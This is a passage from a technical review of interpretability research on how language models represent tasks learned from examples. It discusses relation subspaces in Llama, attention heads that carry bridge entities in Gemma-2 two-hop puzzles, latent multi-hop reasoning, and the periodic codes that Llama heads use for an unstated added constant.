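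Using more data to find the subspace reduced its size from 69 dimensions to 61 or 62, where it levelled off, so better estimation doesn't close the gap. The size also stayed between 68 and 74 dimensions as the number of examples in the prompt rose from 2 to 12. The team presents this stability as evidence of a real bottleneck, which seems reasonable. But they didn't vary the number of relations, so the results can't show how the number of dimensions grows as a model has more tasks to distinguish.

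The mismatch is much larger in a translation experiment. The prompts paired English words with French or Spanish ones without naming the language, so Llama had to infer which to use. Only two rules were possible, and the average states for two rules differ along one dimension, but the procedure selected 92. Nearly all of these dimensions must hold something other than the choice of language, most likely the translated word itself.

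The method was likely to find answers, because the team fitted the subspace to the vectors that score the correct answer tokens. If they had used 34 relation labels as targets, the cross-covariance could have had at most 34 directions of non-zero strength. In a further test, they replaced some of the relevant examples with irrelevant ones and measured how closely the state's direction within the subspace aligned with an ideal direction, defined by the correct answer's vector. Alignment fell along with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.787, as expected if the subspace largely reflects how strongly the model favours the right answer.

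The patches have the same problem. Suppose the query is "France", and the clean run is about to produce "Paris" but the corrupted run "Lyon". By the second-to-last layer, the clean state probably already favours "Paris". Copying the directions that separate "Paris" from "Lyon" would then correct the output even if those directions held no information about the relation "capital of". Hendel and colleagues avoided this by taking their vector from a dummy query, and Todd and colleagues by averaging over many queries. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, also used dummy queries and found that task vectors worked best in the middle layers of three Gemma 3 models. In Llama, the whole-state patch became strong only after layer 21, perhaps because the answer, unlike the task, isn't available earlier. The comparison is imperfect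 because Li and colleagues patched into prompts without examples, while a corrupted prompt contains misleading examples that can interfere after a middle-layer patch.

The control subspaces don't help distinguish between the two explanations either. A random set of 73 directions contains on average only 1.8% of the squared length of any change to the state, so swapping within it should fail whether the change concerns the task or the answer. Swapping within a subspace fitted to another task's answers should fail too. Each swap inserted a state from the same subject under a second relation, and that state would already have contained the second relation's answer.

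Some evidence does suggest that the subspace represents the task. The team presented five relations in three formats (symbols, questions and ordinary sentences) and used the silhouette score to measure how well the states grouped by relation and by format. The score approaches 1 when groups are tight and well separated and is near 0 when they overlap. Inside the subspace, it was 0.411 for relations and −0.007 for formats, compared with 0.022 and 0.173 outside it. Within the subspace, then, states for the same relation lie close together even when the wording changes. But the answers within a relation are also similar (all capitals, for example, or all languages), so answer vectors alone might produce these groups. The result doesn't conflict with the finding by Opiełka and colleagues that function vectors changed direction when the answer became a multiple-choice letter, because here the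 model has to produce the same word in all three formats.

The two readings are also partly compatible. Yang and colleagues showed that in classification, a subspace built entirely from the labels can serve both to recognise the kind of answer and to pick the right one. The 73 dimensions may work similarly, with the general region indicating the relation and the exact position indicating the answer. In the translation task, swapping the 92-dimensional subspace changed the output language about two-thirds of the time in both directions. Patching was less effective. Moving the subspace from a French prompt into a Spanish one produced the right French word only 29.6% of the time, a recovery of 40.5%, and even patching the whole state recovered only 72.0%. The team suggests that lexical and other factors outside the subspace account for the rest. That doesn't explain why the swap from Spanish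 to French, apparently the same intervention, succeeded 65.3% of the time.

Changing the answer labels while keeping the questions the same can show what a late-layer subspace holds. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, asked two models to judge whether short arguments were valid, answering "1" for valid and "2" for invalid, and looked for the smallest subspace that preserved these judgements. At the last layer they tested in Qwen3-8B, removing a two-dimensional subspace reduced accuracy on unrelated factual questions to 0% when the options were "1" and "2", but had no effect when the options were "A" and "B". By that layer, the subspace served to produce those two digits. The contrast was less clear in Gemma-4-12B. The paper on the 34 relations reports no comparable control.

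Kean and Boix-Adsera got a different result in the middle layers. Removing two dimensions at layer 22 of Qwen, or one at layer 21 of Gemma, reduced accuracy on the logical judgements to chance but largely spared factual questions with the same "1" and "2" labels. This subspace is therefore more than an output channel, but it may hold the verdict on each argument rather than the task of judging validity, because in Qwen, at least, the states inside it separate by whether the argument is valid.

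Patching between different queries would test more directly whether the 73 dimensions hold the task or the answer. For example, one could copy them from a clean capitals prompt that ends in "Egypt" into a corrupted one that ends in "Japan". The model should then answer "Tokyo" if they hold the task and "Cairo" if they hold the answer. The team reports only patches between runs on the same query, for which both explanations predict the same output.

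## Two-hop factual puzzles in Gemma-2-27B

Hong and colleagues did patch between different queries, but they changed the task at the same time. Their puzzles resemble the one about Oshawa. Each prompt lists places of one kind (cities, universities or famous landmarks) and gives either the capital or the international calling code for each. Each place is linked to its answer by its country, which the prompt never names. Researchers call such a link a **bridge entity** and each fact along the way a hop. Oshawa to Canada is one hop, and Canada to Ottawa is another.

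Gemma-2-27B could associate Oshawa directly with Ottawa, or it could first infer Canada and then use that to produce the type of answer shown in the examples. The output would be the same, but the activations should differ. If the model infers the country first, a prompt for the capital of Oshawa's country and a prompt for the calling code of Niagara Falls's country should both produce a representation of Canada, and that representation should still work when a researcher moves it from one prompt to the other. There would be no reason to expect either result if the model associated each city directly with its answer.

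The puzzles covered more than 40 countries, with at least ten places of each kind per country. Gemma needed more examples than for single-step versions of the task, but its accuracy was high with 20 examples.

### The type-corrected patch

To test whether the country transfers, Hong and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Run a normal prompt that pairs cities with capitals and ends in "Birmingham,". The right answer is "London".
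2. Run an alternative prompt that pairs universities with calling codes and ends in "EPFL,", the name of a university in Lausanne. The right answer is 41, the code for Switzerland.
3. Patch a chosen group of heads at the last token, from the alternative run into the normal one.
4. Convert the alternative answer to the type that the normal prompt asks for. The capital of Switzerland is Bern, so compare the logits of "London" and "Bern", and record where "Bern" ranks among all possible next tokens.

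The conversion in step 4 makes this a type-corrected patch. With an ordinary patch, we would check whether "41" became more likely. Here the two prompts differ in the kind of place, the kind of answer and the country, so each thing the heads might carry would produce a different result.

| What the patched heads carry | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | London |
| The finished answer | 41 |
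| The type of answer | 44 (the British calling code) |
| The country | Bern |

Hong and colleagues patched heads in pairs because neighbouring heads in this model share some of their computation. Heads 30 and 31 of layer 24, written (24,30;31), had the strongest effect. Patching this pair from university-and-code prompts into city-and-capital prompts put the corrected answer in the top ten at least 73% of the time and in first place more than 40%. Without the patch, the answer typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The pair makes up about 0.13% of the model's roughly 1,500 heads.

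Other combinations gave similar results, sometimes by also patching a second pair, (35,22;23). When the normal prompt asked for the capital that goes with a university or a landmark, the corrected answer reached the top ten in 59–69% of cases. In the opposite direction, patching both pairs from city-and-capital prompts into university-and-code prompts made the corrected calling code the top answer about 60% of the time.

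Hong and colleagues tested whether the patch might simply have copied the word "Bern" from the alternative prompt, which could already have made it likely alongside "41". On unpatched prompts, Gemma's confidence in the answer of the wrong type was negligible. This doesn't fully rule out copying, since a head's output could contain information about Bern that later layers suppress. But patches worked both from codes to capitals and from capitals to codes. Because the same activation can lead to either answer, depending on the prompt around it, it is hard to distinguish from a representation of the country.

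In the main experiment, the corrected answer did not rank first in up to 60% of cases. Multiplying the patched output by a constant, usually about 2, often raised the success rate, though larger constants sometimes lowered it again. One likely reason for the failures is that other heads continue to supply the original country, so the patched pair has to outweigh them. Another possibility is that the model answers some queries by direct association, which the patch would not affect. Because Hong and colleagues used swaps rather than ablation, their results suggest that the pair is often sufficient to change the country, but not that it is necessary.

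### From the country to the answer

The pair's outputs support the same reading. Hong and colleagues sampled ten prompts for each of the 12 combinations of two countries (Italy and Spain), three kinds of place and two kinds of answer. The outputs of (24,30;31) had high cosine similarity between prompts whose final queries belonged to the same country, whatever the kinds of place and answer. The countries in the worked examples were random, so the outputs must reflect the query.

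This stability contrasts with the function vectors that Opiełka and colleagues studied, which changed direction with the format of the question. However, all 120 prompts are laid out as lists of pairs, so they don't test whether the country's representation would stay stable in another format. Two countries are also too few to show how many dimensions the countries take up.

If the pair in layer 24 supplies "Canada", something else must determine whether the model answers "Ottawa" or "1". Hong and colleagues looked for it using prompts with the same landmarks but with capitals instead of calling codes. The heads with the strongest effects were mostly in deeper layers. Their outputs grouped by the type of answer and barely depended on the place or the country. Shuffling the answers among the examples, so that no rule linked landmarks to answers, changed these outputs little. The heads therefore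 seem to signal that the answer should be a capital without specifying which one, much like the recognition heads that Yang, Cho and Inoue found in classification.

MLPs had weaker effects than attention heads at the last token. The MLPs with noticeable effects came after layer 24, and they too responded mainly to the type of answer.

These results locate two latent variables, the country and the type of answer, in different heads. The country changes with every query, so it is an intermediate fact rather than the task itself. The type of answer is only part of the task, because a model could represent that the answer is a capital without representing that it must be the capital of the country where the place is. Hong and colleagues don't identify heads that represent this link between the place's country and the answer. Gemma may not need such heads if it retrieves the country of a well-known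 place by default.

### More examples, a smaller model and companies

Patching the pair (24,30;31) had a larger effect when the prompt contained more examples. In 20-shot prompts, it brought the corrected answer into the top ten in roughly 70% of cases. In two-shot prompts, it brought the answer only into about the top 1,000 in the same proportion of cases. The pair's outputs already differed somewhat by country with very few examples, and they became less alike as the number of examples rose, with cosine similarity between countries falling towards 0.2. The examples thus appear both to sharpen the representation of the country and to make the later layers act on it.

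The much smaller Gemma-2-2B has a weaker and noisier version of the circuit. A few pairs of heads again had the largest effects, but these effects were much smaller than in Gemma-2-27B, and the heads' outputs separated the two countries less clearly. Hong and colleagues conjecture that components become more specialised as models grow, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The smaller model also solves fewer of the puzzles, and when it fails to identify the country, there is no correct representation to transfer.

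The small model's accuracy with 20 examples also varied in a way that a simple two-step account can't explain.

| Kind of place | Capital | Calling code |
|---|---|---|
| City | 71.7% | 47.5% |
| University | 25.8% | 57.5% |
| Landmark | 66.7% | 23.3% |

The ratio of the small model's accuracy in the first column to that in the second is about 1.5, 0.4 and 2.9 in the three rows. The ratio would be the same in every row if the model identified the country with a probability that depended only on the kind of place, then found the answer with a probability that depended only on the kind of answer. Its accuracy would then be the product of the two probabilities. The model may rely on direct associations for some combinations, or it may fail to work out from some prompts what the examples have in common.

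Hong and colleagues also built puzzles about 36 well-known companies. In one type, the model is given a product and must name the city where its maker has its headquarters. The company is the bridge entity. With 16 examples, Gemma-2-27B solved 73.5% of product-to-founder puzzles, 80.7% of product-to-headquarters puzzles and 88.6% of founder-to-headquarters puzzles. Type-corrected patches worked here too, though less well. The strongest effects came from six pairs of heads, the 0.8% of the model mentioned earlier, including both pairs from the geography puzzles.

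The overlap suggests that some heads carry bridge entities of several kinds, which is good evidence that a few heads hold the model's grasp of the task. But the set grew from one or two pairs to six even though the number of hops stayed the same. Hong and colleagues note that facts about companies are more obscure than facts about countries, and that individual heads distinguished the companies less clearly. The information may therefore be spread over more heads when the facts are harder. The comparison is rough, because they didn't search for the smallest set of heads that worked in each case.

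### Where the country comes from

Hong and colleagues describe the pair in layer 24 as resolving the bridge entity. But they patched only the last token, and a head there could just be copying a country that earlier layers have already inferred at the place name. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) give good reason to think so in *Hopping Too Late*. They studied queries that spell out both relations, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They used Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a separate prompt designed to make the model describe what the activation contains.

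In six Llama and Pythia models, Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity at the end of the song title in 46–75% of the cases that the model answered correctly. It first appeared there around layer 5 to 9 in the five smaller models, and around layer 27 in the 80-layer Llama 3 70B. The final answer appeared later, at the last token of the query. In between, they detected relevant information moving from the title to the last token, mostly in the middle layers.

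Gemma's pair of heads probably belongs to this transfer step. A very small set of heads would then move the country to the position where the model produces the answer, but the model would infer the country elsewhere. The MLPs' role may also be limited only at the last token, since MLPs at the place name could retrieve the fact that Oshawa is in Canada. An estimate of how much of the model the whole two-hop computation needs would have to include these earlier components.

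The sequence also explains how a model can store both facts and still give the wrong answer. If it identifies John Lennon too late, the layers that remain may not contain the fact about his spouse. Biran and colleagues tested this idea with back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position, so that the model can process it again. At least one choice of layers produced the right answer for 32–66% of the queries that a model had originally got wrong. That range is an upper limit on what back-patching could achieve in practice, because they counted a query as fixed if any combination of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has nearly 500 combinations.

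Other studies support the general pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested three Llama 2 models on 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. Changing a prompt so that it described the bridge entity increased the model's internal recall of that entity about 70% of the time. Increasing this recall made the answer more consistent with the model's knowledge of the entity in about 60% of cases, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also cites evidence that models often retrieve the bridge entity correctly but fail to use it in higher layers. A model may therefore answer incorrectly even when one of its heads clearly holds the country.

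### Direct routes and shortcuts

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) is the closest comparison to the Gemma experiments. Khandelwal and Pavlick also gave models examples without naming the bridge entity, and one of their 18 tasks goes from a landmark to its country's capital. They converted activations at each layer of Llama 3 3B into scores over the vocabulary and looked for the intermediate result. The English antonym showed up clearly when the model had to give a word's antonym in Spanish, but when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not show up at all, even if the model answered correctly.

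Most individual cases fell clearly into one group or the other. A model's accuracy on a task was a poor predictor of which route it used. The model tended to skip the intermediate result when adding a fixed offset to its representation of the input closely approximated its representation of the answer, and this fit predicted the route better than accuracy did. Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that their method can miss information the model stores in other forms, so the model may still represent the director even when they did not detect it.

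They ran a patch similar to the type-corrected one, moving an activation from an antonym-to-German prompt into an antonym-to-Spanish prompt about a different word. The original answer's score fell by 0.95. The score for the Spanish antonym of the German prompt's word rose by 0.20, as expected if the activation contained the intermediate result, but the score for its German antonym rose slightly more, by 0.24. The patch replaced the whole residual stream at one position, so it probably carried over the target language along with the antonym. Hong and colleagues separated the intermediate fact from the type of answer more cleanly by patching selected heads.

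Direct routes are a particular concern for geography puzzles. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) took an older set of questions about celebrities and searched a large public collection of training text for documents containing both the person and the answer. They found such documents for all 468 questions about the capital of a person's country and for 456 questions about calling codes. Hong and colleagues used the same two kinds of answer. The places in their Gemma puzzles are different, but they don't describe filtering out puzzles whose subject and answer appear together in training text, so a direct association could have contributed to many of the correct answers.

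The patching results make it unlikely that Gemma relies on direct associations alone. We can't tell from them how often it relies on such associations, because a model could have both a direct route and a two-step one. Repeating the patch on questions without shortcuts would help, and Yang, Kassner and colleagues have built a suitable set. They removed every case in which the starting entity and the answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, along with cases that a model could guess from part of the query. They then measured how often models that knew both facts answered the two-hop query correctly.

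When the bridge entity was a country, the best models succeeded more than 80% of the time. When it was a year, as in asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a person was born, they succeeded only about 6% of the time. Only 166 of the 7,232 test cases involve countries, but the gap is large. GPT-4o answered 7.6% of all the queries correctly without writing out the intermediate step and 92.8% when it wrote the step out. Patchscopes also recovered country bridges more often than year bridges in a smaller model, Mistral 7B. Apart from the company puzzles, Hong and colleagues therefore tested the claim about attention heads only on the kind of bridge entity that models handle best.

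The models in that comparison date from 2024, but hidden reasoning is still difficult in more recent tests. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion weights on up to a trillion tokens and tested whether they could find a birth year through an intermediate person. Most scored near random guessing, and only the largest transformers reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of that advantage.

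### Three hops or more

No published experiment appears to have used type-corrected patching on individual heads for chains of three or more hops. Biran and colleagues expected longer chains to work similarly but tested only two hops. Yang, Kassner and colleagues also stopped at two, because success on two hops was already so rare that a third might have left no correct answers to study.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test. It used Patchscopes on two-, three- and four-hop questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. If a model works through a chain one fact at a time, the first bridge entity should become readable before the final answer. In Llama, the average layers at which each first became readable were as follows.

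| Hops | First bridge entity, at the starting entity | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

The order is as expected with two hops but reverses with four. Liu and colleagues propose that the model recalls many loosely related facts in early layers, guided by the wording of the whole question, and that attention in later layers picks out the relevant ones. This challenges the more common view that models compute intermediate results in stages across layers, which the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) draws from earlier studies.

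A model may not rely on an answer that is readable early, so Liu and colleagues disrupted activations at different positions. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers at the last few tokens did more damage than disrupting the starting entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama, the more capable model, the starting entity mattered much more. The early answers may therefore be closer to educated guesses, which weaker models depend on more heavily. Liu and colleagues' questions also state each relation in words, which gives a model more to guess from than a list of unexplained pairs.

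If longer chains work this way, a search for one small group of heads per bridge entity could fail even when the model answers correctly. Liu and colleagues didn't swap individual heads between prompts, so their results don't show whether such groups exist.

A direct test would also yield few correct answers to analyze. *ImplicitHop* (2026) reports that models combined facts from memory correctly in 37–64% of two-hop chains but in at most 12% of chains with four or more hops. When the prompt supplied the facts, they did much better, and the best model, Kimi, solved 81% of four-hop chains. But such a prompt also names the bridge entities, so they are no longer latent concepts.

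## Numerical rules: adding a constant and tracing a shape

In a puzzle about cities, training text may already link Oshawa with Ottawa, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model inferred anything. Numerical rules largely avoid this problem. In "5, 19. 3, 17. 20, 34. 31," the rule is to add 14, and a model has no particular reason to associate 31 with 45 until it has seen the examples. The latent variable is the constant being added, so researchers can also change it in even steps and check whether the activations change in even steps.

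Two teams have studied the task of adding an unstated constant *k*. *Latent Concept Disentanglement*, the paper behind the conjecture, used a tiny transformer trained only on this task. Hu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-instruct, which had already learned arithmetic from ordinary text. The tiny transformer represents up to 16 constants along a straight line, while Llama represents 30 constants across six dimensions in each of three attention heads.

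### A line of constants in a small model

Hong and colleagues' tiny transformer had two layers, with one head in each, and used 128-dimensional vectors. Every whole number was a single token, so the model had no access to individual digits. All the pairs in a training sequence shared one constant. The constants started at 1 and rose in steps of three, so a model trained on four of them had to distinguish 1, 4, 7 and 10. With 4, 8 or 16 constants, accuracy reached about 100%.

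Hong and colleagues looked for where the model held the constant, *k*, by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a variable from an activation. The probes could first recover *k* at the output of the second layer's attention head, and the answer in that layer's MLP. It seems that the head brings *k* to the last position, where the query number already is, and the MLP combines the two. Probes show only that information is present, although Hong and colleagues call this causal evidence.

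They then averaged the head's output over 200 sequences for each constant, which gave one task vector per constant, and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most (the first component), then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. With 4, 8 and 16 constants, the first component accounted for more than 99.9% of the variance, and the task vectors lay along it in order of the constants' size.

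Steering provided the causal test. Hong and colleagues took the task vectors for the smallest and largest constants, *t*₁ and *t*ₖ, and replaced the head's output with a mixture,

(1 − β) *t*₁ + β *t*ₖ.

If the model reads the constant from its position on the line, a mixture should make it add an intermediate constant. With the constants 1, 4, 7 and 10, for example, setting β to one third should make it add

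(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 10 = 4.

The model's first choice was usually the answer for the intermediate constant, and this answer was among its top three choices almost every time.

When Hong and colleagues trained the model on a harder version of the task, with 32 constants in steps of one, the task vectors formed a small helix (a curve shaped like a coiled spring) instead of a line, and accuracy reached only about 90%. Two components held 84.48% of the variance and three held 96.1%. Odd and even constants lay on separate arcs. Larger numbers can't explain the extra dimensions, because the range of constants shrank from 1–46, with 16 constants, to 1–32. The model had more constants to distinguish and they were closer together, but the experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which mattered.

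### Circles and rectangles

In the circle task, each sequence consisted of points around a circle centred at the origin, and the model had to predict the next point. The latent variable was the radius, which ranged from 1 to 4. It is easy to infer because it equals the distance of any single point from the origin. The starting angle, step sizes and direction of travel also varied.

Hong and colleagues trained models on 16, 32 and 64 radii and computed task vectors for 24 evenly spaced radii. Two components accounted for 97.05%, 96.44% and 93.68% of the variance in these vectors, respectively. The vectors formed a smooth curve, again ordered by radius. Mixing the vectors for the smallest and largest radii made the model draw points whose distance from the origin was closer to the intermediate radius than to either of those two.

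The direction of travel, clockwise or counterclockwise, is a second latent variable. In a model trained on 32 radii, the two directions produced separate curves in the same plane. Two components accounted for 93.55% of the variance for clockwise sequences, 96.32% for counterclockwise ones and 89.1% for both together, so slightly more of the variation lay outside the plane when both directions were included.

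Hong and colleagues also varied the two side lengths of a rectangle centred at the origin, each between 1 and 4. The task vectors for 64 combinations of lengths formed a smooth two-dimensional sheet, with 91.97% of the variance in two components. They report no steering experiment on this sheet.

The results are clean, but the method limits how many dimensions it can find. As with the averages for the 34 factual relations, the task vectors for *K* versions of a task span at most *K* − 1 dimensions. The vectors for four constants could span only three, so finding a single dimension is only mildly surprising. The result for 16 constants is much more informative because their vectors could have spanned 15 dimensions, and those for 24 radii could likewise have spanned 23.

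Because each task vector is an average over many queries, it reflects the constant rather than any one answer. But the averages show only how the constants are arranged relative to one another, and a model might need other directions to use them. The steering results suggest that the line is enough when the rest of the model is left intact.

The model had too few heads to test the claim about heads, and it used its 128 dimensions only for this task. Hong and colleagues see this exclusive use as a strength because the geometry can have come only from the task. A pretrained model, by contrast, has to fit the same constant alongside everything else it represents.

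### Finding three heads in Llama

Hu and colleagues used constants from 1 to 30. With five examples, Llama-3-8B-instruct answered 87% of the queries correctly. To find the heads responsible, they could have used the ranking by Todd and colleagues, which scores each head separately. But a head that has little effect alone may matter in combination with others, so they chose the heads jointly:

1. For each constant, average each head's output at the last token over many prompts.
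2. Give each of the model's 1,024 heads a coefficient, multiply its average output by that coefficient and add up the results.
3. Insert the sum into prompts without examples, and adjust the coefficients to make the right answers more likely while using as few heads as possible.
4. Keep the heads with the largest coefficients.

This procedure selected 33 heads. The vector built from them gave 85% accuracy on prompts without examples, compared with 31% for the top 33 heads in Todd and colleagues' ranking. The two sets shared 13 heads. So a poor result from one ranking method doesn't show that a task is spread over many heads.

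Hu and colleagues then reduced the set further by replacing the outputs of some of the 33 heads with their averages over all 30 constants, which erases only the information about *k*.

| Heads that keep information about *k* | Accuracy without examples |
|---|---|
| All 33 | 85% |
| The 11 in layers 13 and 15 | 83% |
| The best three | 79% |
| The best two | 61% |
| The best one | 21% |

The best head, head 2 in layer 15, reached 85% accuracy on its own when its output was multiplied by six, far higher than without amplification. The second head reached 83% and the third 66% when multiplied by five, while no other head in the two layers exceeded 19% at any strength. So one head out of 1,024 carries almost all the information about which constant to add, but its normal output is too weak to determine the answer alone.

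The three heads determine which number the model adds, but they don't carry all of its information about the task. The other 30 heads still contributed their average outputs, which may encode that the answer should be a number, or even that the model should add.

The three heads are also only partly necessary. When Hu and colleagues replaced their outputs with averages on ordinary five-shot prompts, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. When they did the same to 20 random sets of three from the other 30 heads, accuracy stayed at 86% or higher for 95% of the sets. The three heads therefore matter much more than the rest. But if only these heads carried information about *k*, accuracy should have dropped to about the level of guessing, so other heads must carry some of it too.

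### Other models and a related task

The May and October 2025 versions of the paper report the same three heads in Llama-3-8B-instruct. The October version adds three other models, and in each, Hu and colleagues again narrowed the search to three heads, all in a single layer.

| Model | Five examples | Larger set of heads | Three heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 87% | 85% | 79% |
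| Llama-3.2-3B-instruct | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 75% | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 34% | 29% |

In the two smaller Llama models, the inserted vector worked better than the examples it came from. Averaging over many prompts may remove errors the model makes when inferring the constant from a single prompt.

Qwen is an exception. It was the best of the four at the task, but the larger set contained 210 heads, more than a quarter of the model's heads, and recovered only 34%. A weighted sum of all its heads reached 61%. This may be because Qwen splits numbers into digits, whereas the Llama models represent every number below 100 as a single token. A vector that has to produce "45" one digit at a time may need different information at each step. The evidence that three heads are enough therefore comes from one family of models.

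*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a related task, off-by-one addition, in Gemma-2 9B. The examples read "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", so the model has to do the sum and then add an unstated 1. Activation patching on 100 four-shot prompts highlighted a few "function induction" heads in late layers, together with heads that attend to the previous token. Models use a similar pair of heads to copy repeated text. The paper suggests, but does not establish, that the later heads may write the function "+1" where an ordinary induction head would write a token. It leaves the role of the MLPs to later work.

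The examples in an arithmetic prompt don't always convey a rule. In *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025) found that on basic arithmetic, a consistent layout guided four models more than the correctness of the examples did. They also derived function vectors, but these may largely represent a format, because the model can read the operation from the query. When the task is to add an unstated constant *k*, the model can get *k* only from the examples.

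### How six dimensions encode the number 14

Each head in Llama-3-8B-instruct produces an output with 128 dimensions. For each of the three heads, Hu and colleagues applied principal component analysis to 30 average outputs, one per constant, and found that six components accounted for 97% of the variance. When they discarded the other components, accuracy fell only from 79% to 76%. Thirty vectors could have varied along as many as 29 dimensions, so six is well below the maximum. However, each head has its own six dimensions, so the three together could take up as many as 18.

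The coordinates along these components rise and fall as *k* increases. Hu and colleagues recombined the six components into six directions whose coordinates closely follow waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. A wave with a period of 10 has the same value for 4, 14 and 24, so it carries information about the units digit but not the tens digit.

The table below shows how such a code distinguishes 14 from other constants. The values are for idealised waves that all have a height of 1 and peak at zero, except for the second wave of period 10, which is shifted by a quarter of a cycle.

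| Period | *k* = 4 | *k* = 13 | *k* = 14 | *k* = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 10 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| 10, shifted | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 25 | 0.54 | −0.99 | −0.93 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.88 | −0.06 | −0.19 | −0.99 |

The first four coordinates are identical for 4, 14 and 24, so only the last two can separate these constants. The last two are nearly the same for 13 and 14, as one would expect from a rough measure of size, but the first four differ widely. The model can therefore distinguish neighbouring constants without a precise measure of size.

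Hu and colleagues tested this division by editing the output of the strongest head. Suppose the constant is 14 and the query is 31, so the answer is 45. If they kept only the four directions for the units digit, the model should usually produce a number ending in 5, but often with the wrong tens digit. Across the 30 constants, the units digit stayed mostly correct even where the full answer was often wrong. When they removed the four directions instead, the units digit was often wrong, and these errors accounted for nearly all the wrong answers. Similar tests supported the role of the two directions for size, although the evidence was slightly weaker for the third head.

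Removing only the direction with a period of 2, which separates odd from even constants, made little difference. Hu and colleagues suggest that odd or even is easy to get right because a random guess is correct half the time. A better explanation may be that this direction is redundant, since two waves of period 10 at different points in their cycle already identify the units digit, and therefore whether the constant is odd or even. In principle, four dimensions could encode all 30 constants. The other two dimensions may make the code more robust to noise.

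The pattern was the same in Llama-3.2-3B-instruct. In Qwen, it took eight components to capture as much of the variance, and only one of the three heads showed clear waves. The outputs of the other two changed abruptly between the ranges 1–10, 11–20 and 21–30, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the way Qwen splits numbers into digits.

### How later examples correct earlier ones

An attention head's output is a weighted sum of contributions from earlier tokens, so Hu and colleagues could trace the signal in the six dimensions back to the examples. Nearly all of it came from the answer tokens. In the example "8 → 22", the contribution from "22" matched the head's average output for *k* = 14 better than its average output for any other constant. When the examples in a prompt used different constants, each answer token still contributed a signal for the constant in its own example.

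The head only copies and transforms the information at "22", so something in an earlier layer must already have computed the difference between 22 and 8 and stored it there. As with the pair of heads that carries the country in Gemma, a very small set of heads transmits the latent variable, but other components appear to compute it.

The five examples in a prompt don't contribute independently. For a given constant, Hu and colleagues measured how strongly each answer token pointed towards the right constant and compared the five positions over 100 prompts. Most of the ten pairs of positions were negatively correlated, so when the signal from one example was unusually weak, the signals from others tended to be stronger. For the strongest head, the negative correlations added up to −2.01 on average and the positive ones to 0.27.

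The effect is larger than these numbers may suggest. Rescale each of the five signals so that it has a variance of 1. If they were independent, their total would have a variance of 5. With the measured correlations, it is

5 + 2 × (−2.01 + 0.27) = 1.52,

or about 30% of that. The total signal for "add 14" is therefore much steadier than five separate estimates would make it.

The adjustment has to happen at the later examples because a token can draw only on the tokens before it. Hu and colleagues interpret this adjustment as self-correction, in which later examples suppress errors from earlier ones. That is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. A direct test would be to weaken the signal at the first example and check whether the later ones compensate. The effect was weaker in the third head of Llama-3-8B-instruct, absent in the weakest of the three heads in Llama-3.2-3B, and clear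 in only one of the three in Qwen.

Wang and colleagues found that a function vector is roughly a weighted sum of what each example contributes alone. With self-correction, the vector may still be a weighted sum, but the examples' contributions depend on one another.

### Ordinary addition in GPT-J

Once *k* has reached the last position, the model still has to add it to the query. Ordinary addition shows how a pretrained model might do this. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave three models problems such as "31+14=", with both numbers from 0 to 99. Neither number is latent, so these problems don't test the conjecture directly, but they show how many heads and dimensions a model uses to represent a number it can read in the prompt.

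Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number *a* as a combination of a straight line and four circles. The formula uses nine quantities:

*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

They call the resulting curve a generalised helix. The sine term for *T* = 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight of the nine quantities vary. The periods 2, 5 and 10 match those Hu and colleagues found for the units digit of *k*. Llama therefore seems to represent an inferred constant much as models represent a number written in the prompt.

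To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a problem with a different first number and patched in the representation of the original number. The patch raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34 at the best layer with the full activation, by 7.21 with only the helix, and by 6.13 with nine principal components. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing the entire activation.

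In GPT-J, a small set of heads moves the numbers and the MLPs do most of the adding:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for *a* + *b*.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few heads, turn this helix into logits for the answer.

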